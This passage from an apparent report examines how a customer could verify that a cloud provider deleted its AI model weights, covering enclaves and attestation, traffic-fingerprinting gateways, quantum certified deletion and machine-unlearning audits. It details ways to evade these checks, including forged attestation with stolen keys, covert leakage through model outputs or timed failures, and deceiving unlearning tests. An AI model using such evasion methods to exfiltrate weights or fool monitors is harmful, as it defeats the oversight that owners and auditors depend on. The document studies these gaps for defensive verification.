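The provider then starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the provider's software never has. During startup, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the factory fuses this key into the silicon of Blackwell GPUs, and no software or firmware can read it.

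The software in the enclave also generates a fresh pair of keys and includes the public one in the signed report. The developer's key server checks that the report comes from genuine chips and that the hashes match software the developer has approved. If both checks pass, the server unwraps the media key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends the result to the enclave. The administrator in the earlier example, who saved the 32-byte media key while a training run was restarting, would now get only an encrypted version, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

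When the contract ends, the provider shuts down the virtual machine and the developer destroys its key-encryption key. Anything left in main memory or on the drives should then be unreadable. GPU memory may be an exception. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that NVIDIA's H100 protects its memory by controlling access but does not encrypt the contents. A verifier therefore has to trust the GPU to clear the weights before the next tenant uses it.

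Google already uses confidential virtual machines to put its weights in other companies' buildings. Google Cloud describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that runs on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs on the buyer's premises. The server must stay in contact with Google's attestation service. If it loses contact for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact resumes, so Google can cut off access remotely. Cirrascale, a specialist cloud company, also offers Gemini on air-gapped machines, which have no outside connection and so cannot use this safeguard.

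### Which software gets the key

Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but somebody still has to check that the software doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a program that loads the model, runs it, returns the answers and does nothing else. The program contains no secrets, so the developer can let the provider and a verifier read its source code. Each can also compile the code and check that the result matches the running program.

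The location of the key server matters too. The provider's own key service is convenient, but the provider, or an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account, could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's premises prevents the provider from doing this but is harder to build securely.

A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and keep it there, as RAND recommended in 2024 for the models most in need of protection. If the key exists only in the enclave's memory, switching off the machine destroys it. But a power cut would also destroy it, so the developer would need another copy of the weights elsewhere.

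### What a verifier could check afterwards

The developer's key server can store the attestation report for every key release. In the earlier example, the log listed 40 key requests, and the provider could have kept the key each time. With attested release, the verifier can check the signature on each of the 40 reports, compare its hashes with those of the approved software, and read that software's source code.

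The developer can't alter a signed report without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold one. If a court has ordered the deletion and the developer wants a copy to survive, an independent party should therefore run the key server or at least receive each report as it arrives.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so an attestation report does not show whether somebody later exploited a bug in the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker could restart a retired version with a known flaw and use it to obtain the key. The verifier should therefore ask whether any approved version had a serious flaw and when the key server stopped accepting it.

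The reports also cover only copies that the developer protected in this way. If the developer trained the model on another rented cluster without an enclave, that cluster held readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and backups outside their design. For especially sensitive models, they suggest either training inside an enclave or destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. The second option again requires proof of deletion.

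### What current GPUs support

In 2023, NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on the H100, the first GPU to support it. Jang reports that H100-generation chips did not support it for large-scale training. The next generation, Blackwell, can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypts the traffic between them. NVIDIA now also lists Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which one protected area covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

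Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs are enough to serve the trillion-parameter model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200. Eight of them have about 1.46 TB, so loading the 1 TB of weights leaves more than 400 GB for users' conversations.

The slowdown depends heavily on the task and the software. The table also includes a test from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) that repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100.

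| Test | Hardware | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Serving with frequent model swaps (Martínez Ibarra and colleagues) | One H100 | About 31–41% |
| Serving a 397-billion-parameter model (NVIDIA) | B300 server | 1–7.5% |
| Serving with standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Serving with well-configured software (Asad and Grunseid) | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3% |
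| Training at 16-bit precision (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | About 10–13% |

NVIDIA sells these GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both sources have a commercial interest. But Asad and Grunseid ran each test with and without protection on the same machine, and published the bad results along with the good ones.

Every command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands and changing how the software copies data back from the GPU remove most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove, and training generates a lot of that traffic.

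Swapping models is slow because the weights have to cross an encrypted link each time. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, loading 1 TB of weights onto eight GPUs in parallel would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters to a developer that loads the model once and serves it for weeks.

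Frontier-scale training is much less certain. The 14 TB training snapshot from the earlier example would fill the memory of 77 B200s before counting any working data, and large training runs use thousands of GPUs. Confidential mode on the B200 blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data going to another server must take a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this route, so the 10–13 per cent loss they found on a single server is a poor guide to the loss on a large cluster. A new standard for connecting devices to enclaves could make this route unnecessary, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

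Many developers also use other companies' chips. Jang reviewed public documents and found no equivalent on-chip protection in Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and that AMD's GPUs depended on protection from the main processor. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs, so it could protect only part of its computing this way unless Google and Amazon have since added equivalent protection.

### What AI developers have said and done

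Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their design that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the provider's servers and network. The design therefore suits a customer that distrusts its provider, but the paper does not say that Anthropic serves its models this way. Jang reports that in May 2024 OpenAI called for confidential computing on AI chips and Google DeepMind included it in the highest security level of its safety framework.

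Some developers add further protection when their weights leave their own buildings. NVIDIA's examples include Google's Gemini servers and a joint project in which Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, use confidential computing to protect model weights on other companies' premises. SpaceX therefore has a working example of the kind of protection a tenant such as Anthropic might request from it. NVIDIA also offers a "confidential bare metal" arrangement for AI labs, in which the labs run and check the machines themselves so that they don't have to trust the infrastructure provider.

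### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The fullest public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which protects users' data. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that the servers will use personal data only to answer the request and will not retain it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging.

Apple publishes the software image of every production version, and a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running published software. Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part of the design because it lets outside experts check that the software in the data centre is the software they examined. If Apple secretly installed a version that kept requests, users' devices should not send it any.

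In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. This puts Apple in much the same position as a developer that rents machines from a cloud provider. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements the system must meet, some of which would also help protect a tenant's weights.

| Requirement | Promise about users' data | Would it work for a tenant's weights? |
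|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Nothing remains after the response | No, because the weights stay loaded between requests |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical controls back up the promises | Yes, if the key server enforces them |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | Yes |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user | Hardly, because the provider knows which machines the tenant rents |
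| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software | Yes, because the program that loads the weights need not be secret |

Apple's 2026 announcement makes promises about users' data but does not say whether Google could read the models, which is the point that matters most for deletion. Apple built those models with Google's technology, so it may have less reason than most tenants to hide them from Google. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an outside review, points out that Apple could keep its promise not to retain data if the system only answers requests, but not if it also trains models. A tenant's weights pose a similar problem because they have to stay on the machine for months, so somebody has to end their use deliberately.

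A tenant could copy two features of Apple's system. First, Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, and it can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. A verifier could use a similar ledger to see which machines could have received the weights. Second, for components that could leak users' data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors' chips, so compromising one vendor's security is not enough to defeat the check.

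Outside researchers can inspect the published software and use live machines in a research mode. When Apple announced the extension, it said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so anyone relying on an attestation report from the early months would need to check which protections were already in place.

### The provider can open the server

The main objection to all this is that the cloud provider has physical access to the server and control of its operating system. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced that they had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. A news report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker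 must also control the server's operating system.

According to The Hacker News (2025), some of the keys, including those that sign attestation reports, came from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. NVIDIA's GPUs depend on the main processor for part of their attestation, so the researchers could also run AI workloads unprotected while making them appear protected. Two similar attacks on older hardware had come out a few weeks earlier.

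Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Their position is reasonable in that the protections still work against the remote intruders and rogue administrators who cause many real thefts. But the protections give little assurance to a verifier who suspects the provider itself, since the provider has physical access to the hardware.

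A provider with a stolen signing key could falsely claim to be running the approved software in an enclave. The developer's key server would release the media key, and its log would show an ordinary release. The provider could then keep the weights and shut down the supposed enclave on schedule.

This also weakens evidence that verifiers already have. A valid signature on an old report shows that somebody used a genuine chip's key, but not that the key was still inside the chip. The provider could not use a key stolen in June to change a report that the developer had stored in January, but the verifier may be unable to tell when the key was stolen. The report is therefore only as reliable as the machine's physical security up to the report's date.

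The key server should also accept reports only from the machines the developer has rented. Otherwise, the provider might be able to forge an acceptable report using a key stolen from any similar machine, including one it had bought and taken apart elsewhere.

Confidential computing is still a considerable improvement over giving the provider readable weights, which one administrator with remote access could copy in seconds. To copy weights protected by confidential computing, somebody has to find a flaw in the software or tamper with a machine in person, which is riskier and leaves more evidence for an investigator.

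### What must be trusted instead

The verifier now has to trust the chipmakers instead of the provider's account of what its software did. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed and needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own protections. Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's signing keys could approve firmware that leaked the weights. The verifier also has to trust the measured software, but can at least read its source code.

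Trusting the chip makers may be reasonable in a commercial dispute, because NVIDIA has little to gain from helping a provider keep one customer's model. Trusting them is a bigger problem in a treaty between rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into AI chips. They expect that states could get around these features until researchers make substantial progress.

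The verifier also has to trust the building's physical security, which the provider controls in an ordinary rental. An independent party could seal the servers, record who opens them and supervise repairs. Tamper-resistant hardware would also help, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the main US standard for it was not written to address nation-state attackers. The agenda cites estimates from leading firms that stronger protection would take 18 months to four years to develop.

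RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres gives an idea of what such protection would involve. RAND would divide the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is also meant to stop the most capable states, would keep all systems with direct access to the weights on a network with no outside connections. Those systems would run only tested and signed code, and each protected area would have to fit within one building.

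RAND believes that developers could build such facilities today with proven technology. But the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary AI cloud has to accept new software all the time and let technicians open servers to replace failed parts.

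## Can anyone show that no other copy survives?

In most rentals, someone at the provider can read the weights at some point, so the verifier needs to know whether anyone kept a copy. The verifier can't determine this through any exchange of messages with the provider.

1. Two providers own identical hardware, and the customer loads the same trillion-parameter model onto each.
2. One of them secretly copies the 1 TB of weights to a drive that appears in no register, and locks the drive in a safe. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the provider can remove any log entry that recorded it. The declared machines of the two providers are therefore in the same state.
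3. When the contract ends, both providers delete everything on their declared machines in the same way.
4. The verifier sends questions, random challenges and requests for records. The honest provider answers them using its machines, keys and files. The cheating provider has all the same things, so it can send the same answers just as quickly.
5. The verifier receives the same messages from both and has to reach the same verdict on both. A test that passes honest providers 99 per cent of the time also passes this cheat 99 per cent of the time.

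Cryptographers who study deletion accept that a holder of data cannot, in general, prove that no other copy survives. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, call such a proof "impossible in general", because a malicious holder could always make secret copies. *Proving Erasure* (2019) gives the same reason, that nobody can detect the copying of classical information. Better message encryption would not help, because a malicious holder can keep a copy without breaking any encryption.

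The argument holds only if the data is classical (ordinary bits that anyone can copy exactly), the provider can read it, and the provider can move it to another device without the verifier noticing. The provider can't read an archive encrypted under a key that only the customer has ever held, and confidential computing aims to prevent it from reading a running model too.

### Declaring and inspecting every device

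If the verifier knew about every device that could hold the weights, including any drive locked in a safe, it would only need to confirm that each one had been erased or destroyed. The provider could shred the drives, purge them or put them through a proof of secure erasure.

Researchers have proposed similar inventories for future treaties on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They argue that this could start immediately if governments allowed the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a building's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

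These plans depend on AI chips coming through a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Storage drives, however, are sold everywhere, and one is enough to hold the model. An inspector could count every GPU in a building correctly and still miss a drive in an employee's bag.

Counting chips would only slightly limit what a provider could do with a hidden copy. Eight B200 GPUs are enough to serve the trillion-parameter model, but Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

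### Recording everything that leaves

A verifier could instead monitor the data leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves an AI cluster. The aim is to stop an operator from secretly running a forbidden workload and sending out the results, but the same record could reveal that someone had sent out the weights.

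The auditor has to know what the data was, because measuring the volume of traffic would not be enough. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends users 200 million tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around each token. That comes to 40 GB per second, so a terabyte of weights equals 25 seconds of normal traffic.

They would therefore route every connection through a gateway device. The device hashes the contents of the traffic in small batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks a hash and asks the operator to produce the data behind it. A separate, secure computing facility checks that the data matches the hash, then reruns the declared model to see whether it would have produced that output. The verifier never sees the data. If the operator had sent out part of the weights,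 it could not invent an innocent conversation with the same hash.

The gateway also has to block hidden signals. It overwrites unused or arbitrary fields in packet headers with random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate jointly, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let each side see what the other's equipment sends, so they don't need a processor that both trust.

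This would be cheap by the standards of AI data centres. Storing a year of outgoing data from the 100,000-GPU cluster would take about 1,260 PB, or €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues put this at less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, and more efficient formatting would considerably reduce the storage needed. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring equipment at the outer boundary would add less than 0.01 per cent to the data centre's cost.

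Equipment on the internal network would cost more, roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to sample the traffic because there is so much of it. But it could record which storage systems had received checkpoints. In the earlier example, that record might have led an auditor to the forgotten backup on drive B.

A single stolen copy of the weights would still make up less than a millionth of the 1,260 PB in a year of records, so an auditor would need to check nearly four million randomly chosen pieces for a 95 per cent chance of finding part of it. The record also creates another deletion problem, because it contains users' conversations and the operator has to keep it for as long as the verifier may ask questions.

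Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Their design also leaves several ways out:

- **Physical removal.** The proposal assumes that somebody else is guarding the building. The gateway cannot detect a person carrying out a drive, or a hidden radio transmitter.
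- **The model's own answers.** Rerunning a model does not always reproduce its output exactly, so the checks have to tolerate small differences. An operator could use them to hide about 0.1 bits per token. On a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak 1 TB in under three days. In a rental, the provider would first have to tamper with the customer's serving software. Making the model's output exactly reproducible would close most of this gap.
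- **Faked hardware failures.** An operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when to interrupt answers. At that rate the weights would take millions of years, but a 256-bit key would take about six hours. That is enough for a provider that already has an encrypted copy elsewhere.

The proposal covers clusters that serve users. A training cluster may send 14 TB checkpoints to storage in another building, so the monitored boundary would have to include that building.

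### Why the recording has to start first

Suppose the customer uploads the weights in January 2027, an administrator copies them to an outside machine in March, and the contract ends in December 2028. If the verifier installs a perfect gateway that December, it will record an honest deletion and no suspicious traffic, just as it would if nobody had copied the weights.

The recording therefore has to begin before the first readable copy arrives and cover every site that ever holds one. Even then, a complete record shows only that no copy left the monitored sites, so the provider still has to erase or destroy all the storage inside them. A customer that wants this evidence has to require it in the contract before uploading anything, even though the rental may not end for years.

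### Quantum data that nobody can copy

The remaining assumption is that the data consists of ordinary bits. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) starts from the example of a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key gives up any chance of reading what is inside. Returning an encrypted file gives no such assurance, because the holder can keep a copy and wait for the key to leak. But no one can in general copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum ciphertext can work like the safe.

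The scheme uses qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A sender can write a 0 or a 1 into a qubit in one of two ways, called bases. Reading the qubit in the same basis gives the right bit, while reading it in the other gives a random bit and destroys the original. The sender writes a long random string into qubits, picking a basis for each at random and keeping the choices secret. The bits written in one basis produce a mask that hides the message, and the rest are check bits.

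To delete the message, the holder reads every qubit in the check basis, which destroys the mask. It sends the results to the sender, who compares them with the check bits. A holder that wants to keep some of the mask has to guess which qubits carry it. If it reads a qubit in the mask basis, there is an even chance that the qubit held a check bit, and in that case an even chance that the holder's answer is wrong. With perfect equipment, each attempt therefore has a one-in-four chance of being detected. A holder that tries this on 20 qubits goes undetected 0.3 per cent of the time.

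Broadbent and Islam's proof also covers cleverer attacks. It uses an uncertainty relation which, leaving out small error terms, is

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

Here n is the number of qubits. The first term measures how uncertain a cheat remains about the bits in the mask basis (X), given everything it has kept (E). The second measures how much uncertainty its answers (Z′) leave about the bits in the check basis (Z). If the answers are nearly perfect, the second term is close to zero, so the first must be close to n and the cheat knows almost nothing about the mask.

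Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, ran the first experiment with single particles of light. In the basic version, 0.96 per cent of the readings were wrong, well below the 11 per cent at which the method stops working. A version with eight possible states per particle had an error rate of 7.2 per cent, but it could tolerate up to 24.7 per cent and carried more information, about 1.85 bits per message particle.

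In the experiment, only about 1,000 particles a second made it through the equipment, so sending 1 TB of weights would take more than 130 years. The experiment also had no quantum memory, so the receiver had to read or delete each particle as it arrived, but a cloud provider would have to store the particles for the whole rental.

Later papers have made the idea more practical in theory. Earlier schemes with the strongest standard guarantee needed many qubits for each bit of the message. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages, though a terabyte would still take over eight trillion qubits. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) showed how a customer with an ordinary computer could upload data to a provider's quantum computer. Anyone, including a regulator,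 can check the resulting deletion certificate, and the customer can test whether the data has been stolen without destroying it in the process.

The size of the weights may be manageable, because a customer could encrypt them in the ordinary way and put only the 32-byte key into quantum form. The larger problem is that the provider needs to use the weights. Broadbent and Islam's guarantee holds only if the holder of the ciphertext gets the decryption key after producing the deletion certificate. A holder that had the key earlier could read the message without disturbing the ciphertext, save a copy and then produce a valid certificate. A GPU serving a model works with ordinary numbers, which anyone with access to them can copy.

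In principle, the provider could use fully homomorphic encryption to compute on the weights without decrypting them. Chung and colleagues include it among the methods that can support certified deletion. But it is still impractical for large models, so for now certified deletion could at best protect archived weights, and a customer-held key already provides much of that protection.

### What an honest provider has to do

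A provider that wants to delete everything still needs to know what that involves, and many organisations get it wrong. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that European regulators issue a penalty over the GDPR's right to erasure about once every nine days.

Garg and colleagues formally defined deletion for honest data holders by comparing two versions of events. In the real version, a user gives the holder some data and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal version, the user never contacts the holder. Deletion succeeds if the holder's memory, together with everything the rest of the world has seen, looks almost the same in both versions. This means that no test, even with unlimited computing power, can distinguish the two with more than a negligible advantage.

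This definition requires the holder to delete the data and anything derived from it, which for model weights would include quantised and fine-tuned versions. The holder has to track the data from the day it arrives, since it cannot delete copies it has lost track of. It may not pass the data to outsiders, although a weaker version of the definition allows this if the holder forwards the deletion request to them. Even an empty gap between two stored files can violate the definition, because it can reveal the size of the deleted file.

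Applied strictly, the definition rules out records that a verifier needs. A log entry recording that the provider deleted a 14 TB checkpoint would not exist if the customer had never uploaded it, so the entry counts as a trace. A contract based on this definition would have to exempt the records of the deletion itself. Even with that exemption, it would set strict requirements for the provider but give it no way to convince anyone who doubts its honesty.

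### People who might know about a copy

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. Deletion is a clear example, because a verifier can disprove the provider's claim by finding one copy of the weights but cannot prove it by checking a thousand drives and finding none. The verifier can still look for people who know about a copy.

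An employer that monitors its staff's computers and phones could identify anyone who contacted the verifier. To make it easier for employees to speak up, Baker and colleagues propose that the employer regularly send all the relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could check the parts of the employer's declarations that concern their own work.

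For a cloud rental, the verifier could ask each storage engineer separately which systems had held the customer's checkpoints, then compare the answers with the provider's inventory. This would be useful even if nobody is lying, because one engineer may remember a backup that everyone else has forgotten.

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews work against deliberate concealment. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Both were mainly considering large AI projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a project of that kind would be hard to keep secret. But one administrator can copy a terabyte alone, so Baker and colleagues' more cautious view is the better one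 for hidden weights, at least until somebody tries to use them.

Using the copy usually involves more people. Engineers have to install the model, someone has to assign GPUs to it, and managers may wonder why the company's own product has suddenly improved. Customers may also recognise the model from its answers. Baker and colleagues warn that AI agents could reduce the number of people involved, though they expect some human staff to remain.

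### When cheating doesn't pay

A verifier that cannot rule out a hidden copy can try to make keeping one a bad bet. As with false certificates, cheating loses money on average when the chance of detection (p) times the penalty (F) exceeds the gain (G):

p × F > G

This assumes that the provider keeps the gain even if someone catches it.

Suppose the copy is worth $200 million to the provider and the penalty is $1 billion. The expected penalty exceeds the copy's value only if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. At the 2 per cent chance assumed earlier, which might fit a copy that only one administrator knows about, the expected penalty is only $20 million. But if the provider has to involve 12 people to make money from the copy, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5 per cent. The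 expected penalty is then about $215 million, which is more than the copy is worth.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the 12 chances may not be independent. A provider would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. Rewards, however, encourage people to report. Baker and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps bring about. On a $1 billion fine, that would be at least $100 million, which would tempt most engineers to come forward.

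The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If the contract capped the provider's liability at $100 million and no other law added to that amount, the provider in this example would profit from cheating even if it were certain to be caught. A customer should therefore make sure that the cap does not apply to deliberate copying.

Deterrence also works only on whoever would bear the penalty. An administrator who plans to sell the weights and disappear may not care what happens to the company, and a government that wants the model for its own use may not fear a fine.

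## Does verifying machine unlearning solve the problem?

Research on machine unlearning has produced useful tools for catching a provider that uses a hidden copy. Researchers originally designed them to check whether a developer had really removed the influence of someone's records from a trained model.

A method for verifying unlearning does not verify deletion, because it tests for something else.

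### Two ways to unlearn

The surest way to remove records from a model is to retrain it from scratch without them, which researchers call exact unlearning. For a large model, this costs far too much to repeat for every deletion request. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) builds on a cheaper version, in which the developer divides its data into separate shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the small model that used it, which is 2.45 to 4.63 times as fast as full retraining.

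Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. In one method, the developer logs how much each record changes the weights during training, then later subtracts the changes made by the record being deleted. This is quick, but later training steps built on those changes, so some of the record's influence remains.

### Asking the model

An outsider can look for a record's influence by querying the model. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for users to mark their data before handing it over. Each user picks a small pattern, such as four particular pixels, and a wrong label, then applies both to half of their images. A model trained on these images learns to output that label whenever an image contains the pattern.

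After asking for deletion, the user sends the model some marked images and counts the planted answers. In a test on small colour photographs, models trained on the marked data gave the planted answer 95.67 per cent of the time, compared with 7.75 per cent for other models. In 30 queries, a user would therefore expect about 29 planted answers if the developer had ignored the request and about two if it had complied. With 5 per cent of users taking part, the chance of falsely accusing a developer and the chance of missing one that had ignored the request were both below one in a thousand.

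The test also worked when the developer used a defence designed to remove the marks. The rate of planted answers on the photographs fell to 75.9 per cent, which still left a wide gap.

The method works only if users mark their data before training starts and the developer cannot tell who is asking. If it could tell, it could answer each user from a model trained without that user's data. *SMS* (2025), a later scheme in which users plant "seeds", assumes that the developer trains honestly and cheats only when it claims to unlearn.

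The test by Sommer and colleagues checks whether one particular model used the data. They state that it does not check whether the company deleted the data from its storage or other computers.

### Why the finished weights settle nothing

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a verifier who could inspect the weights as well as query the model still could not tell whether a record had contributed, because the same weights can arise with or without that record.

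Each training step averages the corrections suggested by a small batch of examples, and different batches can suggest almost exactly the same average correction. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and the one whose brick is in the castle wants it back, the builder can return the other friend's spare and leave the castle untouched, and nobody could tell from looking at the castle whose brick is in it.

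"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a developer's only auditable claim to have unlearned data is that it ran a particular procedure designed for outsiders to scrutinise. In the terms used for drives, this is a claim about the operation.

### Proving the procedure

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) turns that idea into a cryptographic protocol. The developer publishes hashes that commit it to a dataset and a model. It then proves that it trained the model on that dataset by an agreed method, that it later ran an agreed unlearning method, and that the withdrawn record is no longer in the dataset. Each proof builds on the previous one, so the developer can't quietly put the same record back in a later update.

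The proofs take a lot of computation. Eisenhofer and colleagues started with linear regression, one of the simplest models, trained on 100 records with ten values each.

| What the developer proves | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Retraining it without ten of the records | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Unlearning the ten records by the fastest approximate method | 53 s | 20 s |
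| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

A network of that size has roughly 50 parameters. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples has about 20 billion times as many, and its developer would have trained it on trillions of tokens instead of 100 records. Better proof systems will help, but the improvement needed to handle a model that large is enormous.

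Weng and colleagues instead run the training and unlearning inside an enclave, trusted hardware that signs a statement of what it did. This takes much less computation, but the widely used version of the enclave they chose gave applications only about 94 MB of protected memory. Like other enclaves, it is also vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine.

Neither approach shows that the old files are gone. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe secure erasure as a difficult problem in its own right, and treat proving which model actually answers users as a separate problem. The 2022 version of their paper also doesn't cover a developer that adds a deleted record back under a different user's name. The researchers do say that secure erasure would help verified unlearning, because if the developer could prove it had erased a record, users would not have to check every later update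 for its return.

### Can a dishonest developer pass anyway?

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest developer can pass both planted-marker tests and checks that reproduce its training steps while keeping the information it was supposed to remove.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that some of this cheating is easier to detect than it first appeared. When a verifier repeats a training step on different hardware, rounding makes the result slightly different. They measured these harmless differences and compared them with the errors in forged training records. The errors in the forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier that tolerates only ordinary rounding would reject those forgeries.

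Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, looked at how rare a convincing substitute for a deleted record is. Under some mild assumptions, the share of possible data points that would work shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here ε is the mismatch that the verifier will accept, d is the number of values in a data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 100, reducing ε tenfold would shrink the bound by a factor of 10^50. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which a statistical test might detect. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead builds resistance to forged batches into the cryptographic proof.

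These replies deal with forged records, so they answer only part of the 2024 result and leave the underlying difficulty unresolved. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of the field, a verifier should expect a dishonest developer to control the training data, the logs and the final model, which is nearly everything the verifier might examine. Some schemes assume that this difficulty doesn't arise. *TrustErase* (2026), for example, has an independent authority certify the new model but assumes that the company serving it is "honest-but-verifiable".

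### Looking inside both models

The most accurate recent method runs the model from before the claimed unlearning and the model from after it on the same images, then compares the activity inside them. If the developer has really unlearned some images, the internal response to those images should change more than the response to similar images it was allowed to keep. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) used this method after showing that a developer could deceive tests based on the model's answers alone about 97 per cent of the time without removing what the model had learned.

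Zhou and colleagues measure the change in four ways and require at least two of the measures to stand out. The method was right 98.9 per cent of the time in one set of tests and 94.9 per cent in the other, and it rejected more than 99 per cent of the deceptive models. The tests used image classifiers, which are far smaller than a frontier language model. They also assume that the software reports the internal activity accurately.

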